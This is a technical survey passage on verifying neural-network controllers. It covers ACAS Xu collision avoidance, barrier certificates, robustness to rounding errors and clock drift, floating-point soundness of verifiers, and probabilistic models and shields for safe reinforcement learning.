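Even the two proofs for 19.5 feet per second do not cover everything a pilot might do. Moving closer at each step is not necessarily the worst strategy overall, because a different acceleration now can change what the network advises next.

The 2025 competition used the same 12 systems, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in both years. The main change was speed. For example, one tool cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. In 2026, two tools also verified a quadrotor with twelve state variables over five seconds. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The networks in these tests have at most about a thousand neurons, and most of the proofs cover only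 a few seconds.

The verdict can also depend on how the model represents the loop's timing. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, which idealizes the network as responding continuously, found that the same controller misses the range. Neither model's verdict therefore carries over to the other.

Christensen and colleagues avoid analysing the loop by making the networks reproduce a lookup table exactly. They run a network at every grid point of the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. The combined system agrees with the full table at every grid point, and for HorizontalCAS it is almost a thousand times smaller than the table. The guarantee still covers only a single step, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the combined system's advice does too.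 The two agree between grid points only if the system rounds its inputs.

### When single-step properties are enough

Single-step properties prove the loop safe if together they show that every step preserves an invariant that rules out collisions. From any state that satisfies the invariant, the network's decision and one step of motion must lead to another state that satisfies it. For ACAS Xu, the state would have to include the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, because these determine which network is used next. The ten properties tested in 2017 do not meet this condition, because they require sensible-looking advice in separate regions but do not require the next state to be safe.

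A successful backward search produces an invariant of this kind, namely all the states from which the quantized system never reaches a near collision. One can also describe an invariant with a function B, called a *barrier certificate*. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use three conditions, in which x′ is the state one step after x and λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

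- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every x that is not unsafe.

If B(x) ≤ 0, then λB(x) ≤ 0, and so B(x′) ≤ 0. The condition B(x) ≤ 0 is therefore an invariant, and no unsafe state satisfies it. Conversely, any suitable invariant gives a certificate with λ = 1 and B equal to −1 where the invariant holds and 1 elsewhere.

Teuber and colleagues instead derive the single-step property from a proved control envelope. For vertical collision avoidance, their method proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, and in others it found all the regions with counterexamples.

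A certificate applies only to the unsafe states it was proved for. If a new obstacle appears where B is negative, the second condition fails. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only near the obstacle, changing the controller there if necessary. This worked for all five new obstacles in their tests, with a 16.2% loss in performance. A run can cross between the repaired region and the rest of the state space, so proving each safe separately is not enough. They also check every possible crossing, in both directions, to ensure that the certificate for the side the system enters is zero or negative at that point.

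## Rounding errors and other small disturbances

The proofs about control loops so far mostly treat numbers as exact. For example, a barrier certificate allows states where B is exactly zero, and in those states a tiny error in the speed or the computer's arithmetic can push the system out of the invariant. The damage from a small error depends largely on whether the proof leaves a margin and whether errors build up over time.

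### A robot with no margin

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use a robot driving along a corridor towards a wall to illustrate the problem. Its distance p from the wall must never fall below zero. The robot cannot reverse, and at least once every T seconds its controller picks a speed v towards the wall. The control envelope permits any speed from 0 to a maximum Vmax for which Tv ≤ p. The robot therefore travels at most p before the next decision, so in exact arithmetic it never hits the wall.

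Now suppose the motor can add an error of up to δ to the chosen speed. When the robot touches the wall, the only permitted speed is 0, but the actual speed may be δ, which causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot reverse to undo the drift. If the motor always runs 0.01 metres per second too fast, a robot that "stops" one metre from the wall reaches it after 100 seconds and then drives into it. With a smaller constant error, the same collision happens later.

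Teuber and colleagues detect this weakness in an envelope with a game between two players, Demon and Angel. The names come from the logic behind the proofs, and here Demon is the one trying to keep the system safe. Each round goes as follows.

1. Angel may disturb the sensor reading, within a stated bound.
2. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits for that reading.
3. Angel may disturb the action, again within a bound.
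4. The system moves until the next decision, and Angel makes any choices the environment leaves open.

The envelope is *robust* if Demon can keep the system safe forever, whatever Angel does. An ordinary safety proof shows that every permitted action is safe when there are no disturbances. Robustness requires only one permitted action in each state, but that action must stay safe under every disturbance. If all disturbances are zero, robustness only requires that the envelope always permit some action. An empty envelope fails this requirement, although it trivially satisfies a safety claim because it permits no actions.

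A computer can check a simpler condition that covers one round at a time. For every state in the invariant and every reading Angel can produce, there must be a permitted action whose disturbed versions are all permitted in the true state. If this condition holds, the envelope is robust, but a failure can be a false alarm, because the system may never reach the failing state. The robot's failure is real because the robot may start in the failing state, p = 0.

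Allowing reverse motion fixes the envelope. The robot may now choose any speed v from −Vmax to Vmax, still with Tv ≤ p. At the wall, Demon can choose v = −δ, which keeps the actual speed between −2δ and 0, so the robot never moves forward. The envelope must permit speeds down to −2δ, so δ can be at most Vmax/2, the bound that Teuber and colleagues prove. If a second wall stands behind the robot, at a distance W from the first, they also require δT ≤ W/2 so that the robot has room to back away.

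A robust envelope shows only that a suitable action always exists, and a controller must still choose one every time. With T = 1 and Vmax = 10, one controller computes v = 10p/(p + 10). This is safe in exact arithmetic but leaves no margin for error, because the speed at the wall is 0. Subtracting 0.5 from the output makes the robot back away from the wall. Teuber and colleagues proved that this second controller stays safe when the position reading and the speed are each wrong by up to 0.25. At the wall, a reading that is 0.25 too high gives a speed of about −0.256, and a speed error of 0.25 raises that to −0.006, so the robot still moves backwards.

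### Controllers in fixed-point arithmetic

Small embedded processors often use *fixed-point* numbers, which are integers with a binary point at a set position. A number with k binary digits after the point has a rounding error of at most 2^−k. The tool Daisy bounds the total rounding error of a program and chooses how many bits each variable needs. With 32 bits for every variable, the robot's controller had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 processor cycles. The proof holds for errors up to 0.25, so Daisy could use 17 bits or fewer, which cut the time to 30 cycles.

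The robustness test also exposed a flaw in a realistic envelope for adaptive cruise control, which VerSAILLE had used to prove a network safe. That envelope treats a situation as safe if braking at exactly the maximum rate would avoid a crash. In the tightest such situation, braking slightly below that rate causes a crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope so it no longer relies on exact full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust. The existing network, which has 256 ReLU units, passed the new check with errors of up to 1.0 in its chosen acceleration. The check took about nine minutes, compared with two for exact arithmetic. Daisy then produced fixed-point code whose errors stay within the 1.0 bound.

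A second cruise controller chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating by picking the action with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the choice, so no level of precision keeps every decision the same. The proof has to show that such changes occur only where they do no harm. The proof holds for errors of up to 0.01, and the resulting code uses 29 to 32 bits per variable. The team also produced fixed-point versions of two networks for vertical collision avoidance. The original envelope for these networks tolerated small errors without repair.

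The bound of 1.0 on the cruise controller's acceleration has to cover every error between the ideal output and the car's actual motion. If arithmetic errors use up the whole bound, the brakes must carry out each command exactly, so an engineer has to reserve part of it for hardware errors.

### Safety at the edge

A safety proof can still hold under some disturbances even if its invariant touches the unsafe region. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) considers a cart that must stay between x = −2 and x = 2. The controller sets the velocity at least every half second, and it must choose −1 when x ≥ 1 and 1 when x ≤ −1. The invariant −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 includes the two edges, but from either edge the cart always moves inward. Roughly, Platzer and Qian call a system robustly safe if it starts in the safe region and is strictly inside it at every later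 moment.

If the equations of motion are polynomial, the regions are bounded and the time is limited, every robustly safe case has a formal proof that an algorithm can find. For a given level of disturbance, another algorithm proves either that the system is robustly safe or that it is unsafe under that disturbance.

This is the weakest of the three definitions of robustness compared, and it accepts some systems that any constant error would break. Suppose an object starts at rest at x = 0, must keep x ≥ 0, and accelerates away from zero at a rate of 1. It is strictly inside the safe region at every later moment, so it counts as robustly safe. But if its velocity is always too low by ε, its position after t seconds is t²/2 − εt, which is negative until t = 2ε. The definition guarantees safety only under disturbances that start at zero and grow with time. Rounding errors can be present from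 the first step, so they need a stricter definition, such as safety under some constant error in the equations of motion.

### Clocks that drift

A *timed automaton* is a transition system with clocks that it can read and reset. The standard theory assumes that all the clocks run at exactly the same rate, but real clocks drift. Anuj Puri showed in the 1990s that an automaton can be safe under this assumption but unsafe for every drift above zero.

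*Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (Kordy, Langerak and Polderman, 2010) shows how clock drift can make an error state reachable, using an example with two clocks, x and y. A cycle begins with x at 1 and y at 0. The automaton can wait until x reads 2 and reset x, then wait until y reads 2 and reset y. With perfect clocks, x is back at 1 when the cycle ends. The error state is reachable only if x is 0 at the end of a cycle, which never happens with perfect clocks. But if the clocks disagree by ε in each cycle, x can end the first cycle at 1 − ε and the second at 1 − 2ε, and reach 0 after about 1/ε cycles, so more accurate clocks delay the error but do not prevent it.

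Kordy and colleagues found the same problem in a protocol that synchronises sound and video, which earlier researchers had analysed with ideal clocks. The video may run at most 15 milliseconds ahead of the sound and at most 150 behind. A counter tracks the difference. It falls by 1 every millisecond and rises by 40 with each video frame, and frames should arrive every 40 milliseconds. With perfect clocks and a regular video stream, the counter keeps returning to the same level. If the millisecond clock and the frame clock drift apart, this level slowly changes. The protocol can delay early video but cannot speed up late video, so the lag eventually exceeds 150 milliseconds.

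If the two clocks differ by one part in 100,000, a lag of 150 milliseconds builds up in 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. The protocol can therefore guarantee synchronisation only for a limited playing time, which depends on how precise the clocks are. Drift did not make any of the protocol's other error states reachable, because the clocks they depend on restart with the packets, so errors cannot accumulate. Kordy and colleagues also found, by hand, that the protocol can get stuck if a frame arrives at the last permitted moment, 45 milliseconds after the previous one, when a slightly fast clock already reads more than 45.

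One remedy is to include timing errors in the model. In *Robustness in Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Markey and Sankur survey methods that widen each timing condition by a small amount Δ, to allow for imprecise clocks and for tasks that take more or less time than expected. *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* gives an algorithm for checking safety when the conditions are widened and the clocks also drift. A specification that tolerates one value of Δ also tolerates every smaller value, and *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (2012) searches for the largest value a given specification tolerates.

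If a controller's safety condition depends on the time, a sudden jump in the clock can make the condition impossible to satisfy, which leaves the controller with no permitted action (*Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control*, 2026).

### Why one network can give different answers

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent odd integers above 2^24 (16,777,216). In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use sums of three numbers to show that the result can depend on both the order of addition and the precision.

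| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, single precision rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so the 1 is lost. In the second row, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so it is kept.

A neuron typically adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. According to *TAO* (2025), developers can enforce reproducible results, but doing so slows computation and takes engineering effort. The paper's method for checking that someone else has run a network correctly accepts results within a tolerance chosen for each operation.

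### Bounding the network that actually runs

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement. A *theoretically sound* verifier correctly bounds the output of the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. A *practically sound* verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can produce, whatever order of addition its environment uses. Many verifiers carefully control their own rounding errors, but only to bound the ideal output. Running such a verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound, because the deployed network still rounds.

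The three-term sum shows how a correct bound on the ideal result can exclude the result a network computes. Many verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value and rounds both outward. For (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in single precision, the first sum lies between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so the result lies between 0 and 2, an interval that includes both possible answers. For (2^24 − 2^24) + 1, no rounding occurs, and the interval contains only 1. This correctly bounds the ideal result but excludes the 0 that a network using the other order would produce.

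Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network and uses the same precision and rounding rules. The guarantee fails if the order is unknown or can change. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve the problem, because another order may give a more extreme result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

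Some networks built to test existing verifiers classify handwritten digits normally in some environments and get almost every digit wrong in others. On one GPU setup, a network scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify such a network.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the harmful behaviour in a network that depended on precision. Of three networks that depended on the order of addition, all ten configurations caught the easiest, four caught the second and none caught the hardest. The researchers attribute the four successes to luck, since the theory gives no guarantee for those tools either. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the harmful behaviour in the hardest network, so the verifiers missed behaviour that could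 occur under some order of addition but was not observed.

They conclude that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of addition. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because a developer can bound its rounding error in advance.

### False certificates

A verifier issues a *false certificate* if it reports an input as safe but the network, when executed, violates the property on that input. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a method that is conservative by design. The method certifies that no change of size up to ε alters an image's label. For each competing class, it computes the *margin*, the predicted class's score minus the competitor's, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the margin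 can change per unit of distance between inputs. The image passes if every margin exceeds the corresponding Lε. For example, with a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so it stays positive.

The method calculates L from the most that each layer can stretch its input, which usually overestimates the network's true sensitivity. Murray tested whether this overestimate was large enough to absorb rounding errors, using a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions and so introduces no rounding of its own.

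Murray searched for false certificates in three ordinarily trained models, for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and found them for all three, stopping after 30 per model. But the radii ε were tiny, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in some pixel, so no other 8-bit image lies within such a radius. At the standard radii for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search of 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

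Murray then altered the models to have far larger rounding errors, about a million times larger for MNIST, while behaving almost the same in exact arithmetic. The altered MNIST model classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently when executed. The same search found counterexamples to 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) for the altered Fashion MNIST model and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 model. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

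### Adding rounding to the certificate

Increasing L would not repair the method, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and subtracts separate bounds on the rounding error. If m is the computed margin at image x, the new condition is

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E₂ bounds that difference at every image within ε of x. Moving from x to any of these images lowers the exact margin by at most Lε. In the example above, the margin is 2 and Lε is 1.5, so the image now passes only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5.

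The certifier calculates these bounds one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer are wrong by at most D, the values leaving it are wrong by at most αD + β. Here α is roughly the most the layer can stretch its input, and β is the new rounding error the layer introduces, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

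The error bound for each sum holds for any order of addition, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order. This answers part of the criticism by Szász and colleagues. The theory still assumes standard floating-point rules, so it doesn't cover hardware-specific routines that don't follow them.

The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing for the altered models at the standard radii. The table shows how much the check reduced the percentage of test inputs certified for ordinary models. For the last column, Murray also ran each model in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the bounds.

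| Model | Radius | Ideal arithmetic | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

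The rounding bounds grow with the overall size of the input, while the margin required by the original check grows with the radius ε. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST model. That EMNIST model has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 model but loses only about one percentage point, so the size of the network does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

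Certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray knew of only one other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks of this size, ERAN, and compared the method with it. ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of five image models once Murray included single-precision rounding, even though the comparison favoured ERAN by undercounting that rounding.

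Murray proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified, so a programming mistake could produce a false certificate. Murray checked that the part using ideal arithmetic reproduces the verified certifier's results on the three original image models, and audited the new parts.

The verified network can differ from the one in use in more than its arithmetic. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that exporting a network to a verifier may capture only the operations from one run, or change how the network pads the edges of an image. The certificate then applies to a different network from the one in use. Their framework uses a single definition of the network for both execution and proof in the Lean proof assistant, with explicit floating-point rules, but the GPU routines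 it calls remain unverified.

### Honest and hostile networks

Rounding is probably a minor concern for an honestly trained image classifier that runs in single precision. The known false certificates lie at radii too small to contain another 8-bit image, and on five of Murray's six models the new check certifies nearly as many inputs as the old one. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10, where about 13% of test images pass the old check and fail the new one, even with the measurements. Murray's search found no counterexample for these images, but that doesn't prove they are safe.

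Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the same three models in half precision, which keeps 11 significant bits, the search found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, more than twice the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify any input at that precision.

Control loops need a margin for error even without an attacker. Nobody tampered with the creeping robot or the video protocol, and their errors could be too small to notice in any single step. A safety proof therefore has to show that each output is accurate to within a small bound and that the system stays safe even if an error of that size occurs at every step for as long as it runs.

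The risk is greatest when a user gets the weights from someone they don't trust. An attacker can make the rounding errors large while barely changing the test accuracy, and a certificate based on ideal arithmetic cannot be used to detect the difference. The user needs a check that bounds rounding errors for the precision and software that will run the network. Testing the network in one setup is not enough, since changing the batch size could switch one of the networks built by Szász and colleagues from normal to harmful behaviour.

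## Models with probabilities and models learned from data

Rounding errors have a calculable maximum, so a proof can allow for the worst case, but a camera's errors usually have no such limit. A vision system that detects an obstacle in 99 frames out of 100 may miss it in any particular frame, and in some possible runs it misses it in every frame. The worst possible run therefore ends in a crash, so engineers instead prove the weaker claim that the probability of failure is at most x.

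Strict refinement does not guarantee that a claim about probabilities that holds in the model also holds in the detailed system. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time can produce the same sequences, so each refines the other. But a limit on the chance of ten heads in a row may hold for the fair coin and fail for the other. To preserve such limits, the relation between the model and the system must also compare probabilities.

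### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a transition system in which the current state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* chooses the actions. If the controller is fixed, these choices can represent details that the model leaves open, such as the exact position within a zone.

Let Fₙ(s) be the highest probability of failing within n steps from state s, over all possible choices. It is 1 if s is itself a failure. For every other state, F₀(s) = 0 and

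Fₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Fₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. A probabilistic model checker computes these values one step at a time. When each model state is a cell containing many real states, a single outcome can lead to several cells. Katz and colleagues, in bounding the probability of an aircraft collision, assign the outcome's whole probability to the worst of these cells, so the result can be too high but not too low. They take the probabilities of the outcomes as known.

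An *interval MDP* gives a range for each probability instead of a single number, and the checker also picks the worst values in those ranges. Suppose a car has two camera frames in which to notice an obstacle, and crashes if it misses it in both. If the chance of a miss is between 0.1 and 0.2 in each frame, the chance of a crash is between 0.01 and 0.04.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines when an interval MDP over-approximates a system with the same states. Matching states must have the same labels, such as "crashed", and for each action of the system, the model must have an action whose probability ranges contain the true probabilities. The system's true failure probability is then no higher than the highest the model allows.

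The ranges have to hold whatever happened earlier in the run. If fog causes the misses, a car that misses the obstacle in the first frame will almost certainly miss it in the second. With a miss rate of 0.1 over all frames, the chance of a crash is then close to 0.1, well above the model's limit of 0.04. The engineer can fix this by adding fog to the model's state.

### How small errors add up

If a model assigns a failure probability of 0.0001 to each step, the predicted chance of failure over 100 steps is about 1%. If the true probability is 0.0011, an error of only 0.001 per step, the system fails in about 10.4% of 100-step runs.

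The general bound uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the model's distribution over next states is always within e of the true one, and that the model and the real system start in the same state and follow the same policy. While their states match, their next states can be drawn jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e and each still follows its own distribution. The two runs therefore stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical runs either both fail or both avoid failure, so the probabilities of failure within T steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^T.

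| Steps | Largest difference for e = 0.001 | Largest difference for e = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 percentage points | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 9.5 |
| 3,600 (an hour at one step per second) | 97.3 | 30.2 |

With e = 0.001, a proved failure limit of 1% over 100 steps therefore guarantees only about 10.5% for the real system.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound even for systems whose states only approximately match. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, failure is impossible in one system and has probability e at every step in the other, so the probabilities of failure within T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T.

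Errors of this size are hard to notice. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an observer sees a 100-step run of the model or of the real system. Even the best possible observer identifies the source only about 55% of the time when the difference is 9.5 percentage points, according to another of Bian and Abate's theorems.

The bound is often pessimistic. Bian and Abate use a simplified model of the weather to compute the chance of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The model gives 0.3654 and the exact answer is 0.3658, a difference of 0.0004, while the bound allows 0.003. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that a similar bound becomes loose over long periods because it assumes the largest possible error throughout and ignores that some runs have already ended. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024)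 attributes differences in the chance of reaching a goal to matching states that can reach it with states that cannot. A model that rounds the probability of a rare failure down to zero makes this kind of match.

The definition of a match matters too. Bian and Abate show that, under some earlier definitions, the failure probabilities of two matched systems can differ by 1 after only two steps. They use a row of states like this one: there are 1,001 states, and the chance that the next step is a failure rises from 0 in the first state to 1 in the last, in increments of 0.001. Each state is a close match for its neighbour. Under those earlier definitions, a match depends only on the probability of entering the row as a whole, so a system that enters at the first state matches one that enters at the last.

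### From data to intervals

Engineers usually have to estimate a neural network's error rates from tests. The Clopper–Pearson method turns a count of successes and failures into a *confidence interval*, which contains the true probability with at least a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If 3,700 independent tests produce no failure, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure probability is about 0.001. To lower that limit to 0.0001, the engineer needs about 37,000 tests without a failure for every state of the model.

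The confidence level also has to hold for all the intervals together. If a model has 100 intervals and each is wrong with probability 5%, about five may be wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted probability of error by the number of intervals. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval needs a confidence of 99.95%.

Cleaveland and colleagues built a model of a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and computed a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. This interval covers only the average rate in the bin, and the network may do worse at the far end than at the near end. They therefore fitted a curve to the detection rate and widened each interval by the curve's variation within the bin. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer data points, so their confidence intervals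 are wider before this adjustment.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The full method's range contained the observed rate for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range was correct only for narrow bins, and a model that used plain averages instead of confidence intervals was wrong for every width. The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true detection rate. The intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although the images came from only 500 approaches and neighbouring ones probably resemble each other.

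Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, works in the opposite order, first looking for a model of perception with which the control loop is provably safe and then sampling to estimate how often the real perception fits that model. Small errors add up here too. If perception has a 99.9% chance of fitting the model at each step, it may fail to fit at least once in about a tenth of 100-step runs.

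### Verifying and validating a vision system

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues combine an interval model with a test of whether the model still fits in a new environment. A neural network estimates the system's state, and a controller acts on the estimate. The controller and the equations of motion are known exactly.

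1. *Abstraction.* Divide the states into tiles. In each tile, run the network many times, sort its estimates into bins and compute a confidence interval for each bin. Then apply the controller and the equations of motion at the corners of each tile to find which tiles can come next.
2. *Verification.* Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow, written 1 − β.
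3. *Validation.* Collect data in the environment where the system will operate. From these data, calculate the probability 1 − γ that the new environment's true probabilities lie within the model's intervals.

The first two steps give a guarantee with one probability inside another:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

If α is 5% and β is 1%, at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a model that contains the true system, and for those models the system fails in at most 1% of runs. For the remaining data sets, the failure rate could be anything. The chance of failure over both the data collection and a single run is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, compared with 1% if the model were certain to contain the true system. For the same amount of data, reducing α widens the intervals and so raises β.

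Validation first treats all distributions over the bins as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using the new data. It draws many distributions according to the updated probabilities and counts how many fall inside the intervals. This gives a guarantee of the same form for the new environment, with γ in place of α.

In one case study, a simulated agent must reach a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each. From ten starting positions, the proved chance of success ranged from 69% to 84%, although the agent succeeded in every simulated validation run. Larger tiles made the proof much weaker. From one starting position, the proved chance of success was 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide and 3.6% with tiles 1.0 units wide.

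In the other case study, a car must climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues proved a 99.91% chance of success from two starting states. In both, the car is already moving at or near its maximum speed and needs only about three or four steps to reach the goal.

The published algorithm corrects for the number of bins within a tile but not for the number of tiles. With α = 5%, up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have a wrong interval. Dividing α by the number of tiles as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and so lower the proved chance of success.

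### When conditions change after the data were gathered

The guarantee from the first two steps applies only to the environment that produced the data. To test the validation step, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the agent's estimates of the waypoint. An error of 2.45 units halved the success rate, and an error of 3 units reduced it to 2.5%. The validation confidence was zero in all ten shifted environments, compared with 65% to 78% in four tests without a shift. They left out smaller shifts, which are probably harder to detect, because they could not tell whether those environments were outside the model.

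These confidences are medians over the tiles, but the theorem requires the intervals of every tile to hold. If the intervals of 20 tiles each hold with probability 78%, independently, the chance that they all hold is less than 1%. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data make the minimum very low. The median works well as a warning signal, but it cannot replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

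Low confidence means only that the proof no longer applies. The new environment is not necessarily dangerous, since a better camera could also produce error rates outside the intervals. If conditions change again after validation, the engineer needs new data or a monitor that detects the change while the system runs.

### Policies optimized on the model

Suppose an agent can choose between 100 routes, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and the model estimates each risk from 20 trials. About 36 of the routes will have no crashes in their trials. The estimate for a route picked before seeing the data is right on average, but an optimizer that picks the route with the lowest estimate will almost always choose one with an estimated risk of 0%.

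Optimization therefore favours actions whose risk the model understates, especially if risky actions also earn more. An optimized policy can also repeat the same error at every step, which brings the total closer to the worst case in the table above. A fixed policy has no such tendency because it was not chosen for its score on the model.

Confidence intervals solve this problem if they hold for all actions at once. If one route has no crashes in 20 trials, the 95% interval for its crash risk extends up to 17%. For 95% confidence that the intervals for all 100 routes are correct together, the interval for such a route must extend up to 34%. If every true risk lies within its interval, the guarantee covers any route the optimizer picks. The data must also cover every state a new policy might visit, including those the old policy avoided.

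Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of model by using them to build *shields*, which block a learning agent's actions when the model shows too much risk. Their own shield gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run, say 10%. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, the agent may assign a budget of 20% to one and 0% to the other, provided it can stay completely safe after reaching the second. The shield allows an action only if the average of the assigned budgets stays within the agent's budget under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

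The experiments covered two versions each of three tasks, including a Pacman game. Agents trained with shields based on plain estimates earned high rewards but often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. Agents trained with shields based on intervals kept to the limit but earned less until more data were available. In some cases the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety check used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so it could miss small violations.

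An engineer cannot rule out an unseen transition by collecting more samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and the observed outcomes have a total probability of at least 99.5%, no other transition is possible, because at most 0.5% remains. But if a disaster has a probability of 0.1% in the real system, the second assumption is false and the model may omit the disaster.

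### Shields that learn during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent trains. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Their default shield also uses the worst-case values in its estimated probability intervals, but the estimation method has no statistical guarantee.

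Such caution can make the agent less safe. Suppose a familiar route has an estimated risk of 6% to 9%, while a safer route that the agent has rarely tried has an estimated risk of 0% to 40%. A shield that considers only the upper ends keeps the agent on the familiar route. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where high-reward states looked safer than less explored ones because the agent visited them more often. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs with an update every 1,000 episodes, and in 12.9% with an update every 250.

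Their shield limits the risk over a fixed number of future steps and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. They tested how many steps it needs to cover. In the *crossroads* task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the *gravity* task, it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe runs, crossroads | Reward, crossroads | Unsafe runs, gravity | Reward, gravity |
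| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
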